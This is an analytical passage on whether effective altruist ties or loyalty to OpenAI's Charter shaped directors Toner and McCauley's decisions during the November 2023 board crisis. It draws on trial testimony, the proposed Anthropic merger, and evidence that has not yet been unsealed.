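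The movement's influence is hard to distinguish from loyalty to OpenAI's Charter, because a director following either would have acted the same way in nearly every situation the board faced. Both put humanity ahead of investors. Nonprofit law also supports putting the mission first. David Schizer, the Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit must serve its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. He also said that a board could not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answers assumed that Musk's version of the facts was true. Still, he reached the directors' position by applying the ordinary rules of nonprofit governance.

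The most informative evidence would come from a case where the Charter conflicted with the movement's usual thinking, and the Anthropic merger may be one. Many effective altruists fear a race between AI companies, and combining two of the leaders would have left one fewer competitor. The Charter also warns against a race, but its promise to help a competitor applies when that competitor is close to building artificial general intelligence, which would have been hard to argue of Anthropic in November 2023. Its commitment to avoid concentrating power unduly counts against such a merger. If notes of the call showed Toner or McCauley arguing that the merger would slow the race, whatever the Charter said, that would be evidence of the movement's influence. Evidence against that influence would be notes showing the directors looking desperately for anyone who could keep the staff from leaving.

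Knowing whom the directors asked for advice would also help. If Toner or McCauley messaged Karnofsky or Moskovitz before the vote, that would suggest they saw the decision partly as a matter for the movement, while messages to a lawyer about their duties would suggest they saw it as a matter for OpenAI. No such messages to Karnofsky or Moskovitz have become public. More evidence may exist, because the court had unsealed only parts of the 2025 depositions before the trial, according to TechYes.

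Even clear evidence that Toner and McCauley were unusually willing to risk the company would not show where that willingness came from. Both had worried about advanced AI for years, and that worry could have drawn them to effective altruist organisations as well as to OpenAI. OpenAI had also wanted people with that concern. Altman had welcomed Toner partly for her interest in safety, and a director chosen for that reason might have put the mission before the company's value even if she had never worked for an effective altruist.
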